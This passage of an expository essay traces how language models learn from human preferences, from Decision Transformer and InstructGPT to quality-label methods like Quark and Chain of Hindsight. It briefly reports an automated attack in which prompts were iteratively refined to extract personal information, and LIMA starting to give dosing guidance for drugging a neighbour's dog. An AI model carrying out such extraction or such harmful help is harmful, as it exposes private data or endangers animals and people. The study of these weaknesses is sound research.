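That change followed work on reinforcement learning outside language. The usual algorithms learn to predict rewards and then choose actions that lead to high ones. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving a network the desired reward as an input and training it to produce the matching actions. The training examples come from past trials. If a robot happened to earn 5 points between steps 10 and 30, its actions in that period become a correct response to the command "get 5 points in 20 steps". Every pair of times in the record gives another example, so a trial of 1,000 steps supplies about half a million. After training, a user can ask for more reward than the robot has ever earned and hope that the network generalises.

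Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied this idea with the architecture behind GPT. They wrote each recorded attempt at a task as a sequence

$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment, $a_t$ the action taken, and $\hat R_t$ the return-to-go, the total reward from that moment to the end. The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it. At test time the user sets the first return-to-go to a high value, the network picks an action, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target, and the cycle repeats.

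One of their examples is finding the shortest path through a network of points, with a reward of −1 at each step until the goal. The training data contains only random walks, most of them long. But even in a long walk, the return-to-go is −3 at the point three steps before the goal. When asked for the highest possible return from each point, the trained model can put together a shorter path than any training walk from the same start.

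In tests on fixed datasets, Decision Transformer matched or beat the leading specialised algorithm, Conservative Q-Learning, on most tasks. It averaged 74.7 on simulated robots, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, but scored only 15 to the latter's 104 on the Atari game Qbert. Chen and colleagues then tested whether their method was just imitating the best attempts in the data. Imitating the top tenth of attempts did about as well as Decision Transformer when data was plentiful, but imitation did far worse on Atari, where they used 1% of the available data.

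*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) repeated the comparison for tasks where the reward arrives only at the end. Imitating the successful attempts, or the top 10% where success was a matter of degree, gave slightly better results than Decision Transformer and took about a third of the training time.

| Test | Decision Transformer | Imitating the best attempts | Imitating all attempts |
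|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Atari Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, Atari Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, finding a key and then a door | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.6% |
| Omori and colleagues, walking robots, average | 75.4 | 78.2 | 38.7 |
| Omori and colleagues, robot arm, success rate | 86% | 89% | 45% |

Omori and colleagues explain the near-tie by noting that, with a single reward at the end, the return-to-go only separates good attempts from bad ones. Preference data similarly gives one verdict per finished answer. The table therefore gives little reason to expect that labelling bad answers will work better than discarding them, except perhaps when data is scarce. Earlier studies had also found that Decision Transformer fails when luck strongly affects the outcome and that it has trouble combining the good parts of different attempts.

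### A ranked list as training text

Decision Transformer appeared in June 2021. The May issue of Branwen's *Gwern.net Newsletter*, published on 11 June, listed among its new writings a proposal called "Decision Transformers: Preference Learning As Simple As Possible". It is a section of the music essay, which Branwen kept revising until at least 2023. The proposal drops both the reward model and PPO, and training is ordinary except for the format of the text.

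Branwen's main example is a text adventure in which a frog claims to be a prince and asks for a kiss. The player's possible replies range from agreeing to typing gibberish, with stomping on the frog and an irrelevant remark about French fries in between.

1. **Write the options in order.** Each training text contains the scene, the word "COMPLETION:" and a numbered list of replies, with the one people liked most first. The comparison of two answers about the sky would look like this:

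> Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence.
>
> COMPLETION:
>
> 1\. Air molecules scatter blue light more than red light.
>
> 2\. The light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff.

2. **Train on the list as text.** The policy learns these documents by next-token prediction, along with novels, reviews or any other useful writing. Labels can record which dataset or which person a ranking came from, so that the model doesn't have to treat everyone's taste as the same.

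3. **Generate from "1."** For a new scene, the program adds "COMPLETION:" and "1." and lets the policy continue. The policy should write the kind of reply that people rank first. A game could let it go on to "2.", "3." and "4." to fill a menu, or restart it at "1." several times to get replies of higher average quality.

4. **Rank existing options by likelihood.** To compare answers A and B, the program calculates how probable the policy finds the list in each order. With $\ell_{AB}$ for the log-probability of "1. A 2. B" and $\ell_{BA}$ for that of the reverse, the policy's chance of preferring A is

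$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\ell_{AB}}}{e^{\ell_{AB}}+e^{\ell_{BA}}} = \sigma(\ell_{AB}-\ell_{BA})$$

If the log-probabilities of the two orders are −40 and −42, the policy favours A with a probability of 88%. Both lists contain the same answers, so a long or unusual answer lowers the probability of both orders. The calculation resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, but it doesn't give each answer a fixed score, so the policy could reproduce circular preferences. A program can rank a longer list by sorting it with repeated comparisons of this kind.

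One network thus both generates and evaluates answers. It can learn from rankings of answers from any source, including people and older models, whereas PPO needs fresh samples from the policy. Branwen left open whether a list of four options should stay whole or be split into six pairs. The proposal differs from the experiments that inspired it. Branwen describes Decision Transformer as learning to predict entire sequences, including rewards and consequences, but Chen and colleagues trained their network to predict only the actions and found that predicting the rest didn't help.

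### Why not delete the loser?

Branwen rejects the simpler plan of discarding the lower-ranked answers and fine-tuning on the winners, because a comparison shows only which answer is better, and both may be bad. Suppose a model writes two replies, at the 10th and 12th percentiles of human quality. Preferring the second is useful guidance, but training on it as the correct answer teaches the model to write at the 12th percentile. The harm is greater if developers later train a stronger model on the same data, because that model would learn to write worse. The robot tests avoid this problem because Omori and colleagues selected the best attempts to imitate using an absolute measure of success, which a single comparison doesn't provide.

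The ranked list only partly escapes Branwen's own objection. The log-probability of a two-item list is essentially

$$\log \pi_\theta(A\mid x, \text{“1.”}) + \log \pi_\theta(B\mid x, A, \text{“2.”})$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the winner, with "1." added to the prompt. If the winners in the data are at the 12th percentile, a policy prompted with "1." will tend to write at the 12th percentile. The losing answer appears only in the second term, so it can improve what the policy writes after "1." only by changing parameters that both terms share. The list does keep mediocre winners from looking like ordinary correct text, and it preserves the information needed to rank new answers.

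Branwen also noted that the best of 200 options is usually much better than the best of two, although both appear after "1." If the comparisons overlap enough, a Bradley–Terry model can place all the answers on one scale, and a numerical score can replace the position in the list. The policy could then learn which winners were poor, and a user could ask for a higher score. Where every pair is unique, Branwen suggested training a separate model to rank the whole dataset, but acknowledged that this makes the method less simple.

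### What the proposal left unknown

Branwen proposed the idea without testing it and listed several weaknesses. Nobody knew how many rankings it would need. Labels for genre or author work with almost any amount of data, but quality is harder to learn from text prediction alone. Branwen hoped that popular games would supply enough choices. AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure that used GPT-2, recorded more than 100 million turns within two months of its launch, although an ordinary turn doesn't necessarily contain a comparison.

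A bigger worry was that models below some size might fail to learn what the order of the list meant, since OpenAI's results had improved strongly with scale. Hobbyists stood to gain most from a simple method, but they might have only models below that size. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters released that June, was possibly too small. The method also has no principled way to explore by generating the answers whose rankings would be most informative. If the training text identifies who made each ranking, a user of the finished model might be able to extract private information about those people.

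Around 2023, Branwen returned to the abandoned goal of better machine poetry and proposed trying methods in a different order. The first step would be to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on a small collection of excellent poems, without comparisons. If that failed, the next step would be to train it on poems preceded by a quality rating and then prompt it with the highest rating, the "5 stars" method that Branwen had earlier expected to fail.

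## What the first instruction-tuned systems showed (2021 to 2023)

While Branwen's proposal went untested, AI companies were building general assistants from the same kinds of data, example answers and comparisons. This work became known as instruction tuning, which means training a language model to carry out requests instead of just continuing text. Developers usually began with supervised fine-tuning, and some then added a reward model and PPO. These systems became the standard evidence in arguments about whether the second stage was worthwhile, although most differ in data and base model as well as method.

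### Imitating the winner or learning the ranking

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from Anthropic, is one of the cleaner comparisons of imitation learning and reward modeling. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using pairs of a better and a worse text. The imitation models learned from the better text alone, with the next-token loss, while the reward models learned from both texts, with the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers then tested how well each kind of model could pick the better of several new texts. They scored texts under the imitation models by average log-probability per token, so that a long answer didn't lose merely because it was long.

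The reward models did much better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as choosing between two summaries from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, and their lead often grew with model size. They had almost no advantage on tasks where an answer was simply right or wrong. In one such task, Anthropic's models wrote new versions of Python functions, and automatic tests sorted the working versions from the broken ones. Imitation did about as well as a reward model at choosing a working version from 100 candidates.

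Askell and colleagues found it intuitive that imitation works less well when answers are ranked than when they are simply right or wrong. To teach a model a ranking by imitation, a developer must train it either on only the best answers, which leaves little data, or on many mediocre ones. Neither problem is serious when all the correct answers are equally good.

The experiment measured how well models judge text, not how well they write it. The researchers expected a policy trained against a better reward model to write better answers, but they didn't train one. Unlike the imitation models, the reward models also learned from the losing texts, so their lead could have come from this extra data as much as from the separate scoring network.

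### InstructGPT

OpenAI extended its summarisation method to the whole range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' answers. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

| Stage | Training prompts | What the annotators supplied |
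|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Example answers |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| PPO | 31,144 | Nothing, because the reward model scored the answers |

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs for a prompt at once. They used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

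PPO alone made the policy worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by adding ordinary pretraining text to the objective:

$$J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the usual RLHF objective, and the last term is next-token prediction, weighted by $\gamma = 27.8$. So the best-known early RLHF system trained on both objectives at once.

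Annotators strongly preferred InstructGPT to every alternative. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times its size. The table compares the largest version with the alternatives, all based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

| Alternative | How often annotators preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
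| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' example answers | 73% |

OpenAI fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, which are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. Each model trained on about a million examples, but both lost to the model trained on fewer than 13,000 example answers. The FLAN model won 30% of comparisons against it, and the T0 model won 27%. All three learned by next-token prediction, so the difference came from the data. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

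The 73% in the last row is the most direct evidence on RLHF. It shows that the second stage as a whole helped, but that stage also added rankings for 33,207 prompts, which the supervised model never saw. Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the top-ranked answers or train the policy directly on the rankings, so they left open the same question as the summarisation work.

OpenAI answered one of nostalgebraist's objections, that the people who judged the models had also supplied the training comparisons. A second group of annotators, who had contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Reward models trained on some annotators' choices also predicted the choices of other annotators 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. PPO took about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning,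 but less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

### FeedME, a simpler method

OpenAI's customers were mostly using models trained by supervised fine-tuning alone. According to the company's model index, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained with a method called FeedME, which fine-tunes on human-written answers and on model answers that annotators rated 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, used a reward model and PPO.

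Both methods could use the same annotations. In OpenAI's labelling software, a contractor first rated each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked them all. The reward model learned from the rankings, and FeedME used the ratings to filter answers.

Suppose four answers get ratings of 6, 5, 4 and 2. The reward model can learn from the six pairs they form, while FeedME discards all four answers. If the ratings are 7, 7, 7 and 3, FeedME discards the fourth answer and trains on the other three as if they were equally good, even if the annotator ranked one above the others. Because a 7 is an absolute judgement, FeedME mostly avoids the danger Branwen saw in deleting the losers of comparisons, which is that the winners may also be bad.

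Filtering can nevertheless take a policy a long way if developers repeat it. Let $q(x,y)$ be the chance that an annotator gives an answer the top rating. If each round draws fresh answers from the latest policy, keeps the top-rated ones and fits them perfectly, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, q(x,y)^k$$

If two answers are equally likely at first and have 0.8 and 0.4 chances of getting the top rating, filtering raises the better one's probability to 67% after one round and 89% after three. The policy after $k$ rounds is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with a KL weight of $\beta = 1/k$ and a reward of $\log q$, where $q$ is an answer's chance of getting the top rating. However, if both answers always get a 7, filtering cannot teach the policy which is better, whereas a ranking can.

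Because FeedME resembles RLHF, people disagree about whether to call it reinforcement learning. OpenAI's version was further from the ideal loop than the formula suggests. The top-rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, according to Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team.

### Comparing the two davinci models

The change from text-davinci-002, which used filtering, to text-davinci-003, which used a reward model and PPO, looks like a natural experiment. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two soon after text-davinci-003 was released. Scale, a data-labelling company, had supplied human feedback to OpenAI, so it had an interest in the result.

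| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying 250 Yelp reviews, four examples in the prompt | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| Average length of a "one-sentence" summary | 23 words | 42 words |

With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 was over 30% more accurate at classifying the reviews than text-davinci-002, and roughly matched the older model's score with examples. When given examples, the newer model did slightly worse, but the difference was 11 reviews out of 250, small enough to be due to chance. Human judges preferred the newer model's explanations about 75% of the time, even though the older model had an example to follow. The newer model could also write rhyming poems, which text-davinci-002 mostly failed to do.

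These results fit the idea that PPO made the model better at following bare instructions, but they can't establish it. OpenAI said it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. The newer model may have had more or better feedback. It may also have gone through FeedME before PPO, in which case the comparison would be between one stage of training and two. Length also complicates the comparison. Scale found that the newer model's summaries were about 65% longer and that the extra length usually improved them, but the summarisation work had already shown that annotators tend to prefer longer summaries.

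For much of 2022, observers assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. OpenAI's paper described PPO, and the company called the models on its service InstructGPT. OpenAI mentioned a "similar but slightly different" training method only in a side note in an announcement. In one much-discussed essay, the writer blamed RLHF for mode collapse in text-davinci-002, its tendency to give nearly the same answer every time. The writer had discussed the problem with dozens of people over several months before learning that the model had not been trained with PPO, and then removed RLHF from the essay's title.

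The correction meant that a model could show mode collapse after plain next-token training. PPO remained a possible cause, since heavily optimised RLHF policies had shown the same fault in the "pls halp" summaries. Some of the samples rated 7 may also have come from earlier RLHF models, in which case text-davinci-002 would have learned to imitate their outputs. The episode showed that experienced users could not tell from a model's behaviour how it had been trained, although they had no matched models to compare.

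### A thousand good examples

In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta and several universities argued that the choice of method mattered less than people thought. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves.

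Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of leading products. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so they are higher than win rates would be. If two equally good models tied on 20% of prompts, each would score 60% on this measure. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged that 44 met the request and 25 of the 50 were excellent.

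Zhou and colleagues explained the result with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their other tests fit this hypothesis. With a smaller LLaMA, up to 16 times as much data brought no improvement, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%. Askell and colleagues had earlier achieved some of the same effect without any fine-tuning, by putting 14 made-up conversations before the user's request.

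LIMA is good evidence that careful supervised fine-tuning can rival a product made with RLHF. It is weaker evidence against RLHF, because the products it was compared with had different base models and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether RLHF would improve LIMA further. They acknowledged that good examples take a lot of effort to write and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. For example, when a user said they planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to give dosing guidelines.

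LIMA also relied on human preferences. For its Stack Exchange examples, the researchers took the top answers to highly rated questions, keeping only those with a score of at least 10 from the site's users. Like FeedME, this filters by rating and discards the rest. During training, the next-token loss on unseen text got worse while LIMA's answers got better, so Zhou and colleagues chose which version to keep by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside. OpenAI had seen the same problem with its supervised models and used the reward model to choose between versions. Next-token loss was therefore a poor guide to what people would prefer, even in systems trained only to imitate.

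Later work supports the hypothesis more for style than for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) surveys studies that compare pretrained models with their chat versions and concludes that much of the difference lies in a small set of stylistic tokens. Its own experiments suggest that the abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be less superficial.

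### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

The strongest case for reinforcement learning in 2023 concerned hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false information as fact. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the creators of PPO, made this case in a talk that April. As The Decoder reported, he compared a pretrained model to a store of facts and fine-tuning to learning how to use it. If the model has already stored the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an annotator's correct answer to a question about its genre teaches the model to report what it has stored. If the model has never encountered *Solo*, a correct answer to a question about the title of the Han Solo film teaches it to guess a plausible title.

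The people writing the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model has learned. Training on another model's answers has the same flaw, since the two models have learned different things. Schulman thought a model could learn phrases such as "I don't know" by imitation, but needed reinforcement learning to learn when to use them.

In the essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) proposed giving a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for admitting ignorance and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. With rewards of 1, 0 and −3, for example, a model that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$ for answering. This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75, so the best policy is to answer above that threshold and otherwise abstain. Developers can choose the threshold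 without knowing which facts the model has learned. But Goldberg noted that a policy that never says "I don't know" can never receive the reward for it, so the model first needs some training by imitation.

Goldberg's second argument was that negative examples expose mistakes. A learner who sees only correct answers can form a wrong idea that none of them contradicts, but will find the mistake if they can propose answers and be told when they are wrong. A third argument was that imitation unfairly penalises a model for wording a good answer differently. Goldberg found this less convincing because supervised training works well in practice.

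None of this requires PPO. Goldberg counted any method that uses an external score as reinforcement learning, which would include rejection sampling. The argument about guessing supports scoring the policy's own answers, but it depends on how good the scores are. Schulman had doubts about OpenAI's reward model because it predicted which answer people would prefer but not how much more correct that answer was, and because annotators might reward "what's convincing, what sounds right" without spotting an error.

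Readers of Goldberg's essay soon raised the InstructGPT results. On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the supervised models did so less often than those trained with PPO. Another reader replied that this comparison pooled all the model sizes and that only the largest supervised model had the advantage. The evidence also has limited relevance because Schulman was talking about facts a model must recall, not facts in the prompt. The annotators who supplied OpenAI's comparisons were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, so the reward model may have learned not to penalise inventions that sounded useful.

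### Testing the argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea directly on a version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the pretrained model each factual question many times, with varied prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on new questions. The accuracy closely followed a straight line:

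$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce. Learning unknown facts therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning known facts raised it. In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts for 50 passes through the data. Accuracy fell to 56% on questions that the pretrained model had consistently answered correctly.

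The harm was also easy to avoid. Stopping after 5 to 10 passes prevented most of it, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When stopped at that point, the model trained only on unknown facts still scored 96% on the same questions. Removing the unknown facts from the training data also worked. Developers can identify these facts by sampling the model's answers and checking them, which weakens the claim that they can't know what a model knows. But this reintroduces two parts of the RLHF pipeline, the policy's own samples and a judge.

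In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models and looked for its cause. After training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, a small Qwen model lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on facts it had known. The researchers then taught it invented facts about things with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, and about things with random codes for names. The realistic names caused many errors about real places, but the random codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. Both kinds of name should have done similar harm if fine-tuning simply taught a habit of answering regardless of knowledge. A main cause was therefore interference, in which learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about similar names such as Milan.

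The remedy also used supervised training. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on only the known facts and kept a frozen copy of it. They then trained it on all the facts, adding to the next-token loss a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the copy's. This cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The penalty works much like the KL penalty in RLHF, which suggests that some of the protection people credit to reinforcement learning could come from the KL penalty rather than the reward.

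Both experiments count errors as hallucinations only on questions that the model could otherwise have answered. Schulman was also worried about questions to which the model never knew the answer, where it should admit ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues explored this in an initial experiment, in which they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" and measured how the model then abstained. The two groups' results show that imitation need not damage what a model knows. Neither group trained a comparison model with reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear whether that method is better at teaching a model to recognise what it doesn't know.

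Goldberg's point about negative examples is easier to separate from reinforcement learning. Askell and colleagues had already trained reward models on the losing texts with a supervised loss. On 29 May 2023, a reader of Goldberg's essay asked whether one could use a supervised loss on preferences "without the RL part". The paper introducing DPO appeared the same week.

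## Training on text labelled with its quality (from 2022)

DPO changes the loss so that a policy can learn from losing answers. Quality labels keep the next-token loss and change the text, so that the policy predicts each answer from its prompt and a label $c$, such as "good" or "bad":

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

Training on an answer labelled "bad" makes that answer more probable after the label "bad", which does little harm if users always prompt with "good". Training on labelled answers is the "5 stars" method that Branwen had expected to fail. It is also a simple form of Decision Transformer, with one label per answer in place of the return-to-go. It worked fairly well, although in most experiments a separate network or program wrote the labels.

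### Replacing PPO with labels

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used labels to make the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 less toxic. Their program repeats four steps:

1. The policy continues each of 85,000 prompts. After the first round, every prompt includes the marker for the best group of answers.
2. Google's Perspective API, a service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is, scores each continuation. The program adds the results to a growing pool.
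3. The program sorts the whole pool by score and divides it into five equal groups, each with its own marker. A continuation from the best group can drop to a lower one as better text arrives.
4. The policy trains on continuations from all five groups, each preceded by its group's marker. The loss is next-token prediction plus a KL penalty.

The method uses no value network or clipping. Lu and colleagues compared the resulting model with their own PPO policy. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a larger GPT-2 predicts the text well.

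| Measure | Original GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 attempts | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, for story prompts unlike those in training | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity, first set of prompts | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |

The toxicity figures are biased in favour of both trained policies, because Perspective supplied the training scores as well as the test scores. When people compared Quark's text with PPO's on the first set of prompts, they judged each less toxic 12% of the time, but found Quark's more fluent 28% of the time and PPO's 18%. Quark therefore roughly matched PPO at removing toxicity and used a simpler loss, but it still needed a separate judge and the policy's own samples.

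In a test on repetitive text, Quark alone did worse than unlikelihood training, the loss nostalgebraist had suggested for bad tokens. Combining the two worked best, raising human ratings of overall quality by 29% over unlikelihood alone. Repetition is easy to trace to particular tokens, so a loss that targets those tokens has an advantage.

### Who writes the labels

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, moved the labels to the start of training. They pretrained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, with a marker for "good" or "bad" before every sentence or line of code. Software, rather than people, labelled the text. A toxicity classifier labelled offensive sentences, a program using fixed patterns and a name recogniser found personal information, and a style checker counted violations of Python's formatting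 rules.

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels each answer for several attributes at once, such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, so a user can ask for an answer that is very helpful but not funny. The method first trains an attribute prediction model on human ratings. This model labels large collections of answers, and the policy learns to write an answer given its prompt and labels. An optional last stage draws new answers from the policy, labels them and trains the policy on them once. In the *HelpSteer* (2023) version, a predictor with 13 billion parameters labelled text on a scale from 0 to 4 for a policy with 70 billion.

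The attribute predictor in SteerLM is a reward model with several outputs. SteerLM drops reinforcement learning but keeps this separate model, which labels the text before policy training begins. This saves memory during training, and the same labels can be used to train many policies.

Only one of the early methods took its labels directly from people's comparisons. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) used fixed templates to turn existing comparisons into text. Its data included 19,578 comparisons of answers to factual questions, Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue.

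| Method | Source of the labels | Largest policy | Training on the policy's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | Classifiers, or a formula for repetition | 774 million parameters | Yes, in repeated rounds |
| Korbak and colleagues | Classifier or rule-based checker | 124 million | No |
| Chain of Hindsight | People | About 6 billion | No |
| SteerLM | Predictor trained on human ratings | 70 billion | Optional, one round |

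### Whether the bad answers help

A bad answer, like the losing answer in a ranked list, can improve what the policy writes after the label "good" only through shared parameters, so experiments are needed to decide whether to keep the bad answers.

Lu and colleagues tested this by training on only the best fifth of the pool. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much less varied. They suspected overfitting to the smaller set of examples. Korbak and colleagues found a similar trade-off in pretraining. Labels cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Discarding bad documents was also effective, and produced the best-formatted Python, but on two of their three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method. Discarding a document because it has an offensive sentence also removes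 grammar and facts that a model could learn from it.

Training on labelled text usually preserved the model's general ability. Models trained this way were slightly better than ordinarily pretrained models at predicting the last word of a passage and nearly as good on a set of language-understanding tasks, but they did worse on programming problems.

Korbak and colleagues also tried adding labels only after ordinary pretraining on half or nine-tenths of the data. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels on the second half and 0.0023 with labels on the last tenth. They then used InstructGPT to write prompts designed to extract personal information, building each round on the most successful prompts from the one before. The fully labelled model took ten rounds to reach the score that a late-labelled model had after one,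 although its score was still getting worse when the test ended.

They left reinforcement learning out of the comparison because their attempts at it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows the value of starting early, but not how labels would compare with a well-tuned RLHF system. Google later used similar markers in a fraction of the pretraining text for PaLM 2. *Steerable by Design* (2026) continues this line of work, but replaces written labels with conditions that a program extracts from each reply. Its baselines include a SteerLM-style policy.

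In the tests of Chain of Hindsight, 75 hired raters chose between summaries or declared a tie. The policies being compared had been trained on the same data.

| Alternative, on summaries | Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight | Raters preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the better answers | 44% | 28% |
| One answer with one quality label | 42% | 30% |
| Reward model and PPO | 45% | 31% |

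Chain of Hindsight beat PPO on dialogue by 37% to 23%, with 40% ties. These comparisons are better than most from the period because they hold the data fixed. The result against PPO is the least reliable because it depends on how well Liu and colleagues implemented PPO, which is notoriously sensitive to implementation details.

The published evidence for SteerLM over RLHF is weaker, because the models compared differed in size and pretraining as well as method. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed SteerLM, reported that a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 on an automatic test, compared with 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF.

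### The nearest test of a ranked list

Chain of Hindsight puts both answers in one training text, which makes it the closest of these methods to Branwen's ranked list. One template has the form "A bad answer is … , a good answer is …" and another puts the good summary before the worse one. The second is almost a two-item ranking, with words instead of numbers.

The policy predicts the second answer with the first in its context, so it may learn what makes one better than the other. It may also learn to copy the first answer, since the two answers in a pair are often similar. Liu and colleagues discouraged this by randomly hiding up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. They left the template's words out of the loss and mixed in ordinary pretraining text.

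Liu and colleagues got good results with GPT-J, which Branwen had worried might be too small for such a format. In smaller models, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning, so there seems to be a size below which the format doesn't help.

This still does not test the ranked list itself. The texts contain pairs rather than longer rankings, and the templates present them in both orders. Liu and colleagues also did not generate from "1." or measure whether the policy could rank new answers by the probability of each order. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the full format.

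### How far a label can move a policy

Suppose a policy writes answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and some judge then labels it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $y$ among answers with label $c$ is

$$p(y \mid c) = p(y)\,\frac{P(c \mid y)}{P(c)} \le \frac{p(y)}{P(c)}$$

The inequality holds because $P(c \mid y)$, the chance that $y$ gets the label, cannot exceed 1. A label that half of all answers receive can therefore at most double an answer's probability. A rarer label can change the policy more, but fewer training examples have it.

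Now let the label mean that $y$ beat a second, independent sample from the same policy. Each sample is equally likely to win overall, so $P(c)$ is one half. Writing $w(y)$ for the chance that $y$ beats a random sample gives

$$p(y \mid \text{win}) = 2\,p(y)\,w(y)$$

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) derives the same expression for fine-tuning on winners alone. In the three-answer example used earlier, answer C has a probability of 0.10 and beats a random sample 80% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Conditioning on a win raises C's probability to 2 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.16. A perfect judge could raise it to at most 0.19, because C can win only if it is one of the two samples, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

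Repeated rounds get past this limit. If the policy learns to write like the winners and its new answers are then compared with each other, the probability of an answer can double again. After $k$ rounds, it can have grown by a factor of at most $2^k$.

| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Conditioned on a win | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 54% |
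| After a second round | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 59% |
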